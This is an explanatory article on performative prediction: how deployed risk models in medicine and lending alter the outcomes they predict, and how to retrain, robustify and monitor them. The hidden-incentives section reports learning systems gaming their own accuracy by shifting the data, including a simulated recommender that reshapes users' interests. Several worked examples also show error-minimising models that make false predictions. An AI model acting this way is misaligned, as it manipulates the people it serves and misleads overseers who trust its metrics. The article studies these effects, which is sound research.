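Putting T into the prediction removes the conflict. The average outcome is then

E[Y] = Σ P(x) × P(t | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, t), summed over all x and t.

Deployment changes the middle factor, the treatment policy, so average survival can rise or fall while the last factor stays fixed. Graph surgery, which calculates risks as if someone had assigned the treatment, leads to the same kind of prediction. In the radiotherapy example, the four survival rates in the table imply these results for 1,000 patients.

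| Who gets radiotherapy | Patients treated | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 600 |
| Slow tumours only | 500 | 500 |
| Fast tumours only | 500 | 600 |
| No one | 0 | 500 |

The medical centre wanted to reduce overtreatment. Treating only fast tumours would have halved the number of treatments without causing any more deaths. The centre instead chose to treat only slow tumours, which saves no more patients than treating nobody. A model with the right survival rates for both choices would have made this obvious, but the centre's model did not, even though it was just as accurate on the centre's records.

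A model that includes T can be invariant without being used well. The four survival rates are correct under every policy in the table, so a calibration check by treatment group would pass even if the centre kept treating the wrong patients. Invariance lets the centre use the model to compare policies, but whether patients benefit depends on which policy it picks and whether doctors follow it. The centre also has to get the survival rate for untreated patients with fast tumours from somewhere other than its old records, and estimating such rates is a separate problem.

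### The two approaches side by side

Van Amsterdam and colleagues distinguish their work from research on invariance because they study "a very specific distribution change", the one the model itself causes, and care mainly about its effect on outcomes. They also point out that guidelines do not use invariance metrics.

| | Invariance | Effects of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a prediction mean the same in another environment? | Do people fare better because someone uses the model? |
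| Data needed | Outcomes from several environments that differ enough, or a correct causal graph | Outcomes with and without the model, or the treatment effects and both treatment policies |
| Source of the shift | Usually external, such as new equipment or a different mix of patients | The model's own influence on treatment |
| What a good result shows | The model does not rely on associations that changed between the environments compared | Outcomes were better than under the old policy in the place studied |

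In the last row, each approach has a gap that the other can partly fill. A model that helped at one hospital may not help at the next. The radiotherapy model led to 100 more deaths at a centre that had been treating everyone. At a hospital with the same patients that had been treating no one, the same model and threshold would leave survival at 50%, because slow tumours do not respond to radiotherapy. The effect of a deployment is not invariant either, even when P(Y | X, T) is identical in both places. Predicting the effect at a new hospital requires both P(Y | X, T) and the local treatment policy.

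Lee and Zrnic (2026) argue in *Partially Performative Prediction* that a shift rarely comes only from the model or only from outside, and they study data that respond to the deployed model while also drifting for other reasons. For example, a readmission model may prompt nurses to call patients while a bad flu season sends more of them back to hospital. An invariance metric would combine the two effects in a single number.

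Guidelines could still use such metrics before deployment. If a hospital group tests a model at several sites while nobody acts on its predictions, the model cannot have caused differences between the sites. Those differences may reveal a shortcut, or they may come from different treatment policies, which the group can check by comparing patients who had the same treatment. This would add to current practice. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the monitoring that the American and European medicines regulators plan for after deployment is mostly about predictive performance. Boeken and colleagues cite a review that found hardly any post-deployment evaluations of the medical AI devices the American regulator approved between 2015 and 2020.

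Once staff act on the predictions, the same metric can penalise a model that works. Suppose the heart attack model predicts a 40% risk for half of the patients at each of two hospitals. Doctors at the first hospital give that group preventive treatment, and its heart attack rate falls to 20%. Doctors at the second ignore the model, and the rate stays at 40%. The gap between the predicted and observed rates is then 20 percentage points at the first hospital, where the model helped to prevent heart attacks, and zero at the second, where it had no effect. Retraining a model that predicts from X alone cannot remove the gap at both hospitals unless both give the preventive treatment or neither does.

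## Training for accuracy on data the model has changed

A hospital whose model no longer fits its data will usually retrain it on recent records. The new model changes care again, so the hospital may have to retrain it a year later. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked whether this cycle ends and, if so, how accurate the final model is. Researchers who built on their paper accept that models change their data and look for models that predict well on the data that results from their use.

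### The distribution map

Let θ be the parameters of a model, such as the weights in a regression. The distribution map D(θ) gives the joint distribution of features and outcomes that arises when people use model θ. It can cover changes in treatment and changes that people make to their own features. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map never changes, so the same model always produces the same distribution.

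A loss ℓ(Z; θ), such as the squared error, measures how badly model θ predicts a single case Z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases. There are therefore two ways to define a good model:

- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.
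- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model produces.

Retraining a stable model on the data that results from its deployment gives the same model. Stability is also easier to check than optimality, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. A bank can deploy a model, retrain it on the resulting data and see whether it changes. To check optimality, the bank would have to compare the model with every other model, each on the data it would produce.

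Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can represent a bank loan. If the bank's predictions had no effect, half of the applicants would have a 70% chance of defaulting and the other half a 30% chance. But high predictions raise the interest rate, so each percentage point above 50% in a prediction adds 0.2 points to the actual risk, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.2 points. The table shows the high-risk half, and the low-risk half is its mirror image.

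| Model | Predicted risk | Actual default rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the risk by almost seven points. It still has the lowest error because its exaggerated predictions push default rates away from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

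### When retraining converges

If the bank keeps retraining, its predictions for the high-risk half go from 70% to 74%, 74.8% and 74.96%. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way under three conditions:

1. The data respond gradually to the model. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′, where the distance between distributions is the average distance one would have to move the cases to turn one into the other.
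2. The loss is strongly convex in θ. It curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, so one model is clearly the best for any given data.
3. The loss is smooth. Its slope changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data.

Retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from any starting point. For squared error in the bank example, β and γ are equal and ε is 0.2, so the factor is one-fifth.

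Without any one of these conditions, retraining can fail. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) discusses a pricing problem where the loss is not strongly convex. For example, if a shop charging a price p sells 100 − 10p items a day on average, and its loss is its negative revenue, the best price is 5, which brings in 250 a day. But retraining treats recorded sales as fixed, and a higher price would then always bring in more, so each round pushes the price up as far as it can go. Cyffers and colleagues also found retraining unstable in classification experiments once the model's effect on the data became significant.

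When the three conditions hold and the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, the stable and optimal parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ. If a model has little effect on its data, its stable parameters therefore perform almost as well as the optimal ones. The optimal parameters are harder to find. Perdomo and colleagues show that the performative risk can curve downwards even when all three conditions hold, so a step-by-step search for lower error may end at the wrong extreme.

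Lee and Zrnic, who also allow for external shifts, describe the data in period t as a mixture,

(1 − αₜ) × D(θ) + αₜ × Pₜ,

where Pₜ is a distribution that the model cannot affect and αₜ is its share. One round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ. If half of the bank's loans had a fixed interest rate, each round would remove nine-tenths of the distance instead of four-fifths. External data can thus make retraining converge where it otherwise would not. The drawback is that the stable model now moves as Pₜ changes. Lee and Zrnic show that the total extra error from retraining is at most proportional to the initial distance plus the total distance that the stable model moves. Retraining on recent data works well if the outside world drifts slowly, but not if it jumps about unpredictably.

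### Thresholds and random mixtures of models

The first condition is a problem for medicine. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%, a change in the prediction from 49.9% to 50% can switch a whole group of patients from no treatment to treatment. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of a gradual response "patently false in practice".

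An example from Perdomo and colleagues, put here in clinical terms, has no stable model. A model gives every patient the same predicted risk θ, and doctors treat everyone if θ is at least 0.5 and no one otherwise. The treatment always prevents the illness, and untreated patients always fall ill. If the model predicts 0, doctors treat nobody and everyone falls ill, so retraining moves the prediction to 1. Doctors then treat everyone and everyone stays well, so retraining moves the prediction back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

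Farina and Perdomo avoid this by drawing the model at random from a mixture. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the combined data from the draws. In the example, the hospital could toss a coin to choose between predictions of 0.5 and 0.499. Half of the patients in the combined data would then fall ill, so no fixed prediction could have a squared error below 0.25. The mixture's error is 0.2505, so it is stable to within 0.0005.

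Stable mixtures exist for every distribution map, however abruptly the data change in response to the model. An earlier method by the same two researchers could find one to within a tolerance δ, but the number of deployments it needed grew as a power of 1/δ. The new algorithm needs roughly d × log(1/δ) deployments for a model with d parameters, so making the tolerance ten times smaller adds a roughly fixed number of deployments. As an example of limited deployments, Farina and Perdomo describe a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. They also prove that if the loss meets the conditions above and εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the models in such a mixture is itself a stable model.

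### A wrong prediction with a lower error

The stable and the optimal model can be very different even when retraining works perfectly. Suppose a clinic predicts how late its patients will arrive, in units of ten minutes, and uses a single prediction θ between 0 and 1 for all of them. The later it expects them to be, the more reminders it sends. Reminders make arrival times less variable but do not change their average, which is exactly on time. The lateness Y then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 − θ, and the performative risk for squared error is

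PR(θ) = (1 − θ)² + θ².

The first term is the variance of Y and the second is the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean. The best prediction for the clinic's existing records is the mean, which is 0 whatever model the clinic starts with, so retraining settles at θ = 0 after one round, with an error of 1. The performative optimum is θ = 0.5, with an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

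The optimal model predicts that patients will arrive five minutes late, although on average they arrive on time. It has half the error of the correct model because the reminders it triggers halve the spread of arrival times. The clinic might benefit from more punctual patients, but squared error doesn't measure that benefit. Squared error falls whenever Y becomes less variable, even if the outcome is bad, because a patient who is certain to die is as predictable as one who is certain to survive.

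Finding this optimum requires knowing how the data would respond to models that nobody has deployed. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) show in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* that data from before the deployment can be enough if the form of the response is known. They study yes-or-no classifiers where each prediction changes the risk by a known linear formula. They derive an estimate of the performative risk from the original data alone and prove that it is right on average. Any class of models that can be learned in the ordinary setting can then be learned in this one too. Learning from the original data is impossible if the response could be anything.

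One of their examples is a patient whose illness worsens from the stress of a bad prognosis. Suppose the chance of progression rises from r to 0.8r + 0.2 when the classifier predicts progression, and stays at r when it predicts remission. For a patient with r = 48%, a prediction of remission is wrong 48% of the time. A prediction of progression raises the risk to 58%, so it is wrong only 42% of the time. The most accurate classifier therefore gives the bad prognosis to everyone whose original risk is above 44%, including patients who were more likely than not to recover before the prediction.

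Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the optimum usually more desirable than a stable model because it has the lowest possible risk. It does have the lowest risk as defined, but in both of these examples it achieves this by making false predictions.

### Hidden incentives

Retraining does not exploit the reminders in the clinic example, because each round treats the existing records as fixed. Krueger and colleagues studied how easily this protection can disappear. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve measured performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method would not produce the behaviour even with unlimited training. They worry that a small change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive to shift the data.

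To detect this, Krueger and colleagues built a test in which a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both have mean 0. If its prediction for the first number is above 0.5, the second number has no variance in the next round. If both variances are normally 1, predicting 0 for both numbers gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number adds 0.25 to its error but removes the second number's error, so the total falls to about 1.25. They count a program as failing to the extent that its prediction for the first number is above 0.5.

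Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts predictions step by step to reduce the current error, almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several copies of a program in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the programs often failed. A copy that happens to predict more than 0.5 has a smaller error in the following round, so the method is more likely to duplicate it. Only the training method had changed, since the measure of error was the same throughout.

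The same behaviour also appeared without selection among copies, in a second test where a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. The training method counts only the current reward, so the program should learn to defect. Yet Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move, produced programs that cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. These programs tend to repeat their moves, so in the training data cooperation coincides with the higher rewards that earlier cooperation brought.

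Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that recommends articles. In the simulation, showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The site often ended up with a single type of user. The extra shift appeared only among programs with an accuracy above 60%. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift. The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it cannot measure how strong the effect is on a real site.

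As a remedy, the researchers tried context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a program reduces the variance in one copy, the next program to arrive there gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten programs and very frequent selection, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. It did not work in the news simulation.

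A hospital group could reveal the same incentive without special software by trying different models at different sites and copying the one with the highest AUC each year. This selects among deployed models much as population-based training does. The radiotherapy model, whose AUC rose as more patients died, would do well under this selection. Rotating the models between hospitals, a form of context swapping, would not help, because the model changes the outcomes of the same patients on whom the group judges it. Context swapping can only help when the benefit of a shift arrives after the model has moved to another site.

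### Worst-case error as a bound

Methods that minimise the worst error over a set of distributions, such as group DRO, were designed for external shifts. They also apply to shifts that the model causes, provided the set is large enough. Let U be a set of distributions that contains D(θ) for every model under consideration. Then

PR(θ) ≤ the maximum, over all distributions Q in U, of E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from Q.

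This follows because D(θ) is one of the distributions in U. A developer can therefore limit a model's error after deployment without knowing exactly how people will respond to it.

The set is hard to choose. For example, the set used in the minimax result for causal predictors is too small if doctors change a treatment that the model leaves out. If the set is too large, the bound is too loose to be useful. In the clinic example, U could contain all distributions with mean 0 and a standard deviation of at most 1. The worst-case error is then 1 + θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Minimising it leads to the correct prediction, because making Y less variable does not lower the worst-case error. But for θ = 0.5 the bound is 1.25, while the actual error is 0.5.

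### When the distribution map is wrong

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, use a set of distributions that changes with the model. They start from a nominal map, the developer's best guess at D(θ). This guess may be wrong because the developer has misjudged how hard it is for people to change their features, has seen too few deployments, or has data mostly from a majority group that responds differently from a minority. For each θ, the set contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) from the nominal one is at most ρ. They choose the model whose worst-case error over its own set is lowest.

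If the true map lies within the sets, the true performative risk of any model is at most its worst-case value, which the developer can calculate from the nominal map before deployment. Xue and Sun also compare how far each method can be from the true optimum. Their limit for the ordinary method depends on how wrong the nominal map is across all possible models, while their limit for the robust method requires the map to be within ρ of the truth only for the model that method selects. They caution that both limits may be loose, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that the robust method has an advantage.

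Their simplest example has the same form as the shop's pricing problem. If the shop expects daily sales to be normally distributed around 100 − 10p with a standard deviation of 20, and ρ = 0.5, the true average could be up to 20 items lower than it expects.

| Price | Revenue if the nominal map is right | Revenue in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (ordinary optimum) | 250 | 150 |
| 4 (robust optimum) | 240 | 160 |

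The robust price costs 10 a day if the shop's estimate is correct and gains 10 in the worst case. Xue and Sun found the same trade-off in experiments on credit data, where simulated borrowers changed their features to get a better score. The more the developer could have misjudged the strength of the borrowers' response, the more the robust method reduced the worst-case error. The ordinary optimum did better when the map was exactly right. In a test on synthetic data with a majority and a minority group, more robustness narrowed the gap between the groups' errors but raised the average error overall.

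The choice of ρ therefore matters, but the training data cannot determine it. Xue and Sun suggest listing the maps one wants protection from and choosing a ρ that covers them, or testing several values on a small sample from where people will use the model. If the set is defined by a limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence, its distributions cannot include any kind of case that the nominal map rules out. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) instead limits how far the cases may move, which allows new kinds of case.

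This kind of robustness does not remove the incentive to shift the data. The table applies both kinds of set to the clinic, assuming lateness is normally distributed and ρ = 0.1. Its figures follow from Xue and Sun's formula but are not in their paper.

| Prediction θ | Actual error | Worst case over the fixed set | Worst case over the moving set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.82 |
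| 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.40 | 0.79 |

The best choice is the correct prediction when the set of distributions is fixed, but about 0.63 when the set moves, which is even further from the truth than the ordinary optimum. When Y is less variable, the distributions around it are less variable too, so shifting the data reduces the worst-case error as well.

Robust retraining avoids this. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) build the set around the data from the last deployment and keep it fixed while they train the next model. They prove that repeating this converges to a robust version of a stable model. In a simulation of people adapting to a classifier, their method converged faster than ordinary retraining and predicted better on new data. At the clinic, it would lead back to θ = 0 if the set treated early and late arrivals alike. Wang and colleagues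 prove convergence for a related method that lets the size of the set depend on the model and needs only a small improvement in each round rather than full retraining.

Cyffers and colleagues study a classifier that accepts some people and rejects others, where those who belong in the rejected class change their features to look like the rest. Under their assumptions, which include a linear score and a shift proportional to its weights, the performative risk exactly equals the worst-case error when an opponent can move those people's features within a certain limit. Larger weights raise this limit, so the best model has smaller weights when the response is strong. This may explain why earlier researchers found that retraining works well with a penalty on large weights. The performative risk also remains convex however strong the response is, which makes the optimum much easier to find. The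 result requires that the shift makes classification harder and that people's true class stays the same when their features change.

### A low error and more deaths

The radiotherapy example shows what a hospital would do if it followed these methods. Retraining lowers the centre's survival prediction for fast tumours from 50% to the 30% seen without treatment. Both figures are below the 60% threshold for treatment, so the policy doesn't change and the new model is stable. The table compares the retrained model with two others under the same rule.

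| Predicted survival, slow and fast tumours | Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors among 1,000 patients | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | Slow tumours only | 500 | 0.210 |
| 70% and 61% | Everyone | 600 | 0.236 |
| 60% and 61% | Fast tumours only | 600 | 0.241 |

The stable model is also performatively optimal. To get treatment for patients with fast tumours, a model has to predict that more than 60% of them will survive, when only 50% survive with treatment. Any model that saves the extra 100 patients therefore has a higher error. Retraining and a perfect search for the optimum both select the harmful model, which is perfectly calibrated on the data it produces.

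The same conflict arises whenever an institution hopes to change the outcome it predicts. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If a pupil graduates because of that help, the model's prediction counts as an error.

The loss does not have to be a prediction error, and in the shop's problem it was revenue. The centre could set the loss to 1 for each patient who dies and 0 for each who survives. The performative risk would then be the death rate, and the two models in the table that save more patients would be better than the stable one. But retraining could not find them, because the deaths in the records do not depend on what a new model predicts. Every model has the same loss on those records, so every model is stable under this loss. To find the two better models, the centre would need the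 distribution map.

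## Estimating what a deployment does to outcomes

To find out whether its radiotherapy model lowers survival, the medical centre needs only the survival rates with and without the model in use, not the whole distribution map. However, it can observe only one of these rates at a time. Boeken and colleagues treat this as a problem of moving between two environments, "not deployed" (D = 0) and "deployed" (D = 1). The centre has outcomes from one environment and wants to know the average outcome in the other.

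### An update that undoes the benefit

The deployment effect, as before, is the change in E[Y] when a hospital starts to use a model. Boeken and colleagues add the retraining effect, which is the change when a newer version replaces the one in use:

retraining effect = E[Y | new version in use] − E[Y | old version in use].

The performative bias, the change that deployment causes in E[Y | X], is what spoils the training data for the newer version. An example with three periods shows how. X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y = 1 is a bad outcome. If nobody acts, its probability is

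1 / (1 + e^(0.5 − X)),

which rises from 38% at X = 0 to 62% at X = 1. Staff act whenever the model predicts a risk of at least one half, and their action always prevents the outcome.

| Period | Model in use | Who gets flagged | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nobody | 0.50 |
| 2 | Trained on period 1 | Everyone with X above 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Retrained on period 2 | Nobody | 0.50 |

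In the second period, only people with X below 0.5 can still have the bad outcome. Averaging their risk over the whole population gives ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.22, so the deployment effect is −0.28. The records from that period contain no bad outcomes for people with X above 0.5, so a model retrained on them predicts a risk of zero for those people and less than one half for everyone else. It flags nobody, and the average risk returns to 0.50. The retraining effect is +0.28, which cancels the benefit of the deployment.

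The paper reports the rate of about 1 in 33 quoted earlier for the second period, but that rate does not follow from this formula. Getting it would require a risk curve more than twenty times as steep. The direction of each effect is the same whichever rate is used.

Nobody acted in the third period, so its records look like those of the first, and a model retrained on them would flag people again. If the hospital kept retraining, the formula implies that the average risk would alternate between 0.22 and 0.50.

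### Scores that swing or settle

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, work out when retraining behaves like this. In their set-up, doctors act more strongly when the score is higher, and each new score estimates the risk that remained after they acted on the previous one. For patients with given features, the new score is a function h of the old one, and h slopes downwards because a higher score leads to more treatment and so to a lower risk. Retraining leaves exactly one score unchanged, the z for which z = h(z). If the slope at z is −1 or steeper, the scores end up swinging between two values unless they start at z. If the doctors' response is gradual enough, the scores converge.

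Suppose a group has a 60% risk without treatment, and each percentage point in the score leads to enough treatment to lower the risk by half a point. Successive scores are 60%, 30%, 45% and 37.5%, approaching 40%. If each point lowered the risk by a full point, the scores would alternate between 60% and 0%.

The 40% is performatively stable, and Liley and colleagues accept that doctors will more readily trust a score that holds steady. But they show by counterexample that the limit does not always give the fewest bad outcomes for a given amount of treatment. A doctor could also easily mistake the 40% for the risk without treatment, and so underestimate that risk by 20 percentage points.

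Retraining can also hide a cause. Suppose a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take patients off the drug. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is. A better method of fitting the score can also produce one that performs worse after deployment than its predecessor did, because each score changed the data on which the hospital measured it. The hospital may then reject the better method.

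The most practical remedy that Liley and colleagues discuss is a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. Their outcomes show the risk without the score's influence, and if the hospital picks them at random, comparing them with the other patients amounts to a clinical trial. However, the held-out patients lose whatever benefit the score brings. For example, if the high-risk patients have a readmission risk of 40% without a nurse's call and 20% with one, holding out 100 of them causes about 20 extra readmissions and lets the hospital estimate the 40% risk with a standard error of five percentage points. Holding out 400 halves the standard error but causes about 80 extra readmissions.

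Liley and colleagues also suggest keeping every old score and having doctors act on each in turn, with the new score last. Each score then describes patients as they are when doctors act on it. In a simplified version, this can bring everyone to the same level of risk, but for some patients the scores become chaotic. There is also no limit to what the necessary treatment could cost. This part of the paper did not go through peer review.

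### Filling in the outcomes of the other environment

A hospital that cannot hold patients out has to infer what would have happened to them. Boeken and colleagues prove that records of X and Y from one environment are not enough for this without further assumptions. The hospital also needs a domain pivot, which is a set of measured variables, X and Z, that makes the outcome independent of deployment:

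Y ⊥ D | X, Z.

If a readmission model affects patients only by changing whom nurses call, then Z can be the call, provided that no unrecorded factor influences both the calls and readmission. This is the stability of P(Y | X, T) from the radiotherapy example. The hospital has to record Z in both environments but needs outcomes from only one. The method, repeated regression, has three steps:

1. In the environment with outcomes, fit a regression of Y on X and Z.
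2. In the other environment, use this regression to estimate an outcome for each case from its X and Z.
3. Average the estimates to get E[Y], or regress them on X to get E[Y | X].

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital wants to know the deployment effect before deploying a model. Half of its patients are at low risk and half at high risk. Nurses already call some patients, chosen at random.

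| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted if nobody calls | 10% | 40% |
| Readmitted if a nurse calls | 8% | 20% |
| Share called now | 20% | 20% |
| Share nurses would call after seeing the predictions | 10% | 80% |
| Readmission rate now | 9.6% | 36% |
| Estimated readmission rate with the model | 9.8% | 24% |

Overall readmissions would fall from 22.8% to 16.9%, a deployment effect of −5.9 points. Everything except the fourth row comes from existing records. To get that row, the hospital can show the predictions to one nurse and record whom that nurse would call, while a colleague who has not seen them makes the real decisions. Boeken and colleagues propose this arrangement for doctors. Once a model is in use, the hospital can instead ask for the intended treatment before revealing the prediction. The fourth row is probably the least reliable, because people's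 stated intentions may differ from what they do on a busy ward.

The calculation also needs overlap, meaning that every combination of X and Z that occurs in the environment without outcomes must also occur in the one with them. The three-period example, as written, does not meet this condition. Nobody received the treatment in the first period, so those records contain no information about its effect. In the second period, everyone with X above 0.5 received it, so there are no records of their outcomes without it. Boeken and colleagues still report recovering the original risk curve with a flexible logistic regression. That can only work by extrapolating the curve from people with X below 0.5 to those above. The true curve in this example is also logistic, but a hospital can't assume that its own risk curve has the same form as its model.

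Regressing the estimates on X in the third step gives what Boeken and colleagues call the baseline predictor, the risk for each kind of patient when the model is not deployed. Retraining the model to predict this risk instead of the latest outcomes would prevent the relapse in the third period. Boeken and colleagues prove that the baseline predictor is the best basis for an alarm in one simple case, where staff act only on alarms and know the risk that remains after treatment. In that case, treating patients whenever their baseline risk is above the remaining risk gives the lowest possible risk with the fewest treatments.

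The method can handle missing outcomes too, if X and Z also account for which ones are missing. For the bank whose loan officer interviews borderline applicants, Z would have to include what the officer learned in the interview. The bank would also have to lend to some of the riskier applicants, since otherwise there is no overlap.

Sometimes an institution has a record of its predictions but not of how people responded to them. For this case, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose a second model that predicts Y from both X and the first model's output. This generally fails if the output is a fixed function of X, but they identify three situations where it can work. The first is when the system adds random noise to its predictions, as some do for privacy or fairness. The second is when the first model is much more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. The third is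 when the system has only a few possible outputs. For example, two almost identical borrowers may land in different risk bands, and a jump in defaults at the boundary then shows the effect of the band. All three require the institution to have stored its predictions, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say common data collection practice needs to change to ensure this.

### Risk under a stated treatment

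The baseline risk of 36% in the readmission table is correct for a hospital whose nurses call one patient in five. A nurse deciding about a particular patient needs the 40% and the 20%. Prediction under intervention estimates these separately for each possible treatment t:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, do(T = t)).

Sperrin and colleagues advise estimating a patient's risk without the intervention, which is the case t = 0. Unlike the baseline risk, these estimates remain correct when the treatment policy changes.

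Estimating them from records requires two conditions, no unmeasured confounding (the records include every factor that affects both treatment and outcome) and overlap (every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment). Both fail if doctors do not record frailty and give radiotherapy only to patients who are not frail. Recording frailty would fix the first, but overlap would still fail because no frail patients at the centre got radiotherapy.

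Doctors can use the model without entering a patient's frailty. If past records include frailty, and doctors treated some but not all patients of each kind, the centre can estimate survival separately for frail and other patients and then average the estimates. For fast tumours, this gives the correct survival rates of 50% with radiotherapy and 30% without. The method is repeated regression again, with frailty and treatment as Z.

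Checking such a model is harder than building it, because the hospital sees each patient's outcome under only one treatment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts a patient's risk of readmission with and without a follow-up appointment. One measure of its quality is the positive predictive value, the share of patients predicted to be readmitted who actually are. For the predictions without an appointment, the hospital would want to know what this share would be if none of those patients had an appointment.

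Suppose the model marks 200 patients. Without an appointment, 60% of the 100 with heart failure would return, and so would 30% of the other 100, so the true value is 45%. Doctors give appointments to 80 of the heart failure patients and 20 of the others, which leaves these patients to check:

| | Without an appointment | Readmitted | Chance of no appointment | Weight | Weighted readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
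| Heart failure | 20 | 12 | 0.2 | 5 | 60 |
| Other patients | 80 | 24 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 30 |

The raw share, 36 out of 100, is too low because the patients most likely to return mostly got appointments. Inverse probability weighting corrects this by dividing each patient's count by their chance of getting the treatment in question. Each of the 20 heart failure patients counts as five, and the weighted share is 90 out of 200, or 45%, which is correct.

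If doctors had left only one heart failure patient without an appointment, that patient would have a weight of 100 and would largely determine the result. Such large weights become more common as the model improves and as doctors follow it more closely. The method also assumes that doctors chose based on recorded features, which we cannot confirm from the data. Randomising the appointments would make this assumption unnecessary.

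### Monitoring patients whom nobody treated

Hospitals have to check their models continually. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that if a model predicts risk under standard care, a hospital can limit monitoring to the patients who got standard care, because the additional treatment did not alter their outcomes.

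Tracking a model's error rate among untreated patients can cause false alarms when doctors change whom they treat. Suppose a model puts half of the patients in a low-risk group, where 10% have the outcome under standard care, and half in a high-risk group, where 60% do. It predicts "no" for the first group and "yes" for the second, so it is wrong for 10% of the first and 40% of the second. While doctors trust the model, they treat 90% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group. Nine in ten untreated patients are then low-risk, and the error rate among untreated patients is 13%. If doctors lose interest in the model and treat half of each group, that error rate rises to 25%. The model is as good as before, but a chart of its error rate would suggest that it had become much worse. In a simulation where doctors' trust changed, Feng and colleagues found that a chart of the overall error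 rate raised far more false alarms than intended.

Their solution is to compare patients with the same predicted risk. A change in the mix of untreated patients then does no harm, provided that one of two assumptions holds:

- Among patients with the same predicted risk, treatment is unrelated to the outcome they would have had under standard care.
- Treatment is related to that outcome, but the resulting bias stays the same over time.

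The second assumption allows for doctors choosing sicker patients for treatment based on signs that nobody records. If 40% of all patients with a certain score would have the outcome under standard care, but only 30% of the untreated ones do, the monitored rate is ten points too low. If that gap stays the same, a rise from 30% to 35% among untreated patients still means that the rate for all patients under standard care has risen from 40% to 45%.

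To detect a change, they use a cumulative sum chart, a tool from industrial quality control. In its simplest form, it adds up the differences between outcomes and expected risks, and the statistic after patient t is

C(t) = max over starting points s of |Σ (Yᵢ − pᵢ)|, summed over patients i from s to t,

where pᵢ is the risk expected for patient i if nothing has changed. The maximum is there because nobody knows when the change began. If the expected risk is 20% and the true risk rises to 30%, each patient adds 0.1 on average, which comes to 20 after 200 patients. Chance alone typically moves a sum of 200 such differences by about 6. The full version also weights each difference by features such as the predicted risk, so that it can pick up a change confined to high-risk patients.

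The chart raises an alarm when C(t) crosses a limit. Feng and colleagues set this limit by repeatedly simulating outcomes for the same sequence of patients as if nothing had changed, and choosing the level that only a fixed share of the simulations cross. The false alarm rate stayed near the intended 10% when enough data were available at the start, but was higher when there was too little data.

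Doctors' trust still affects how quickly the chart detects a real problem. In one simulation, the risk changed most among patients who were already at high risk. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, few of those patients remained to be monitored, so the alarm came much later. Feng and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to collect more data in such cases, for instance by withholding the model's recommendations from some patients at random, where that is ethical.

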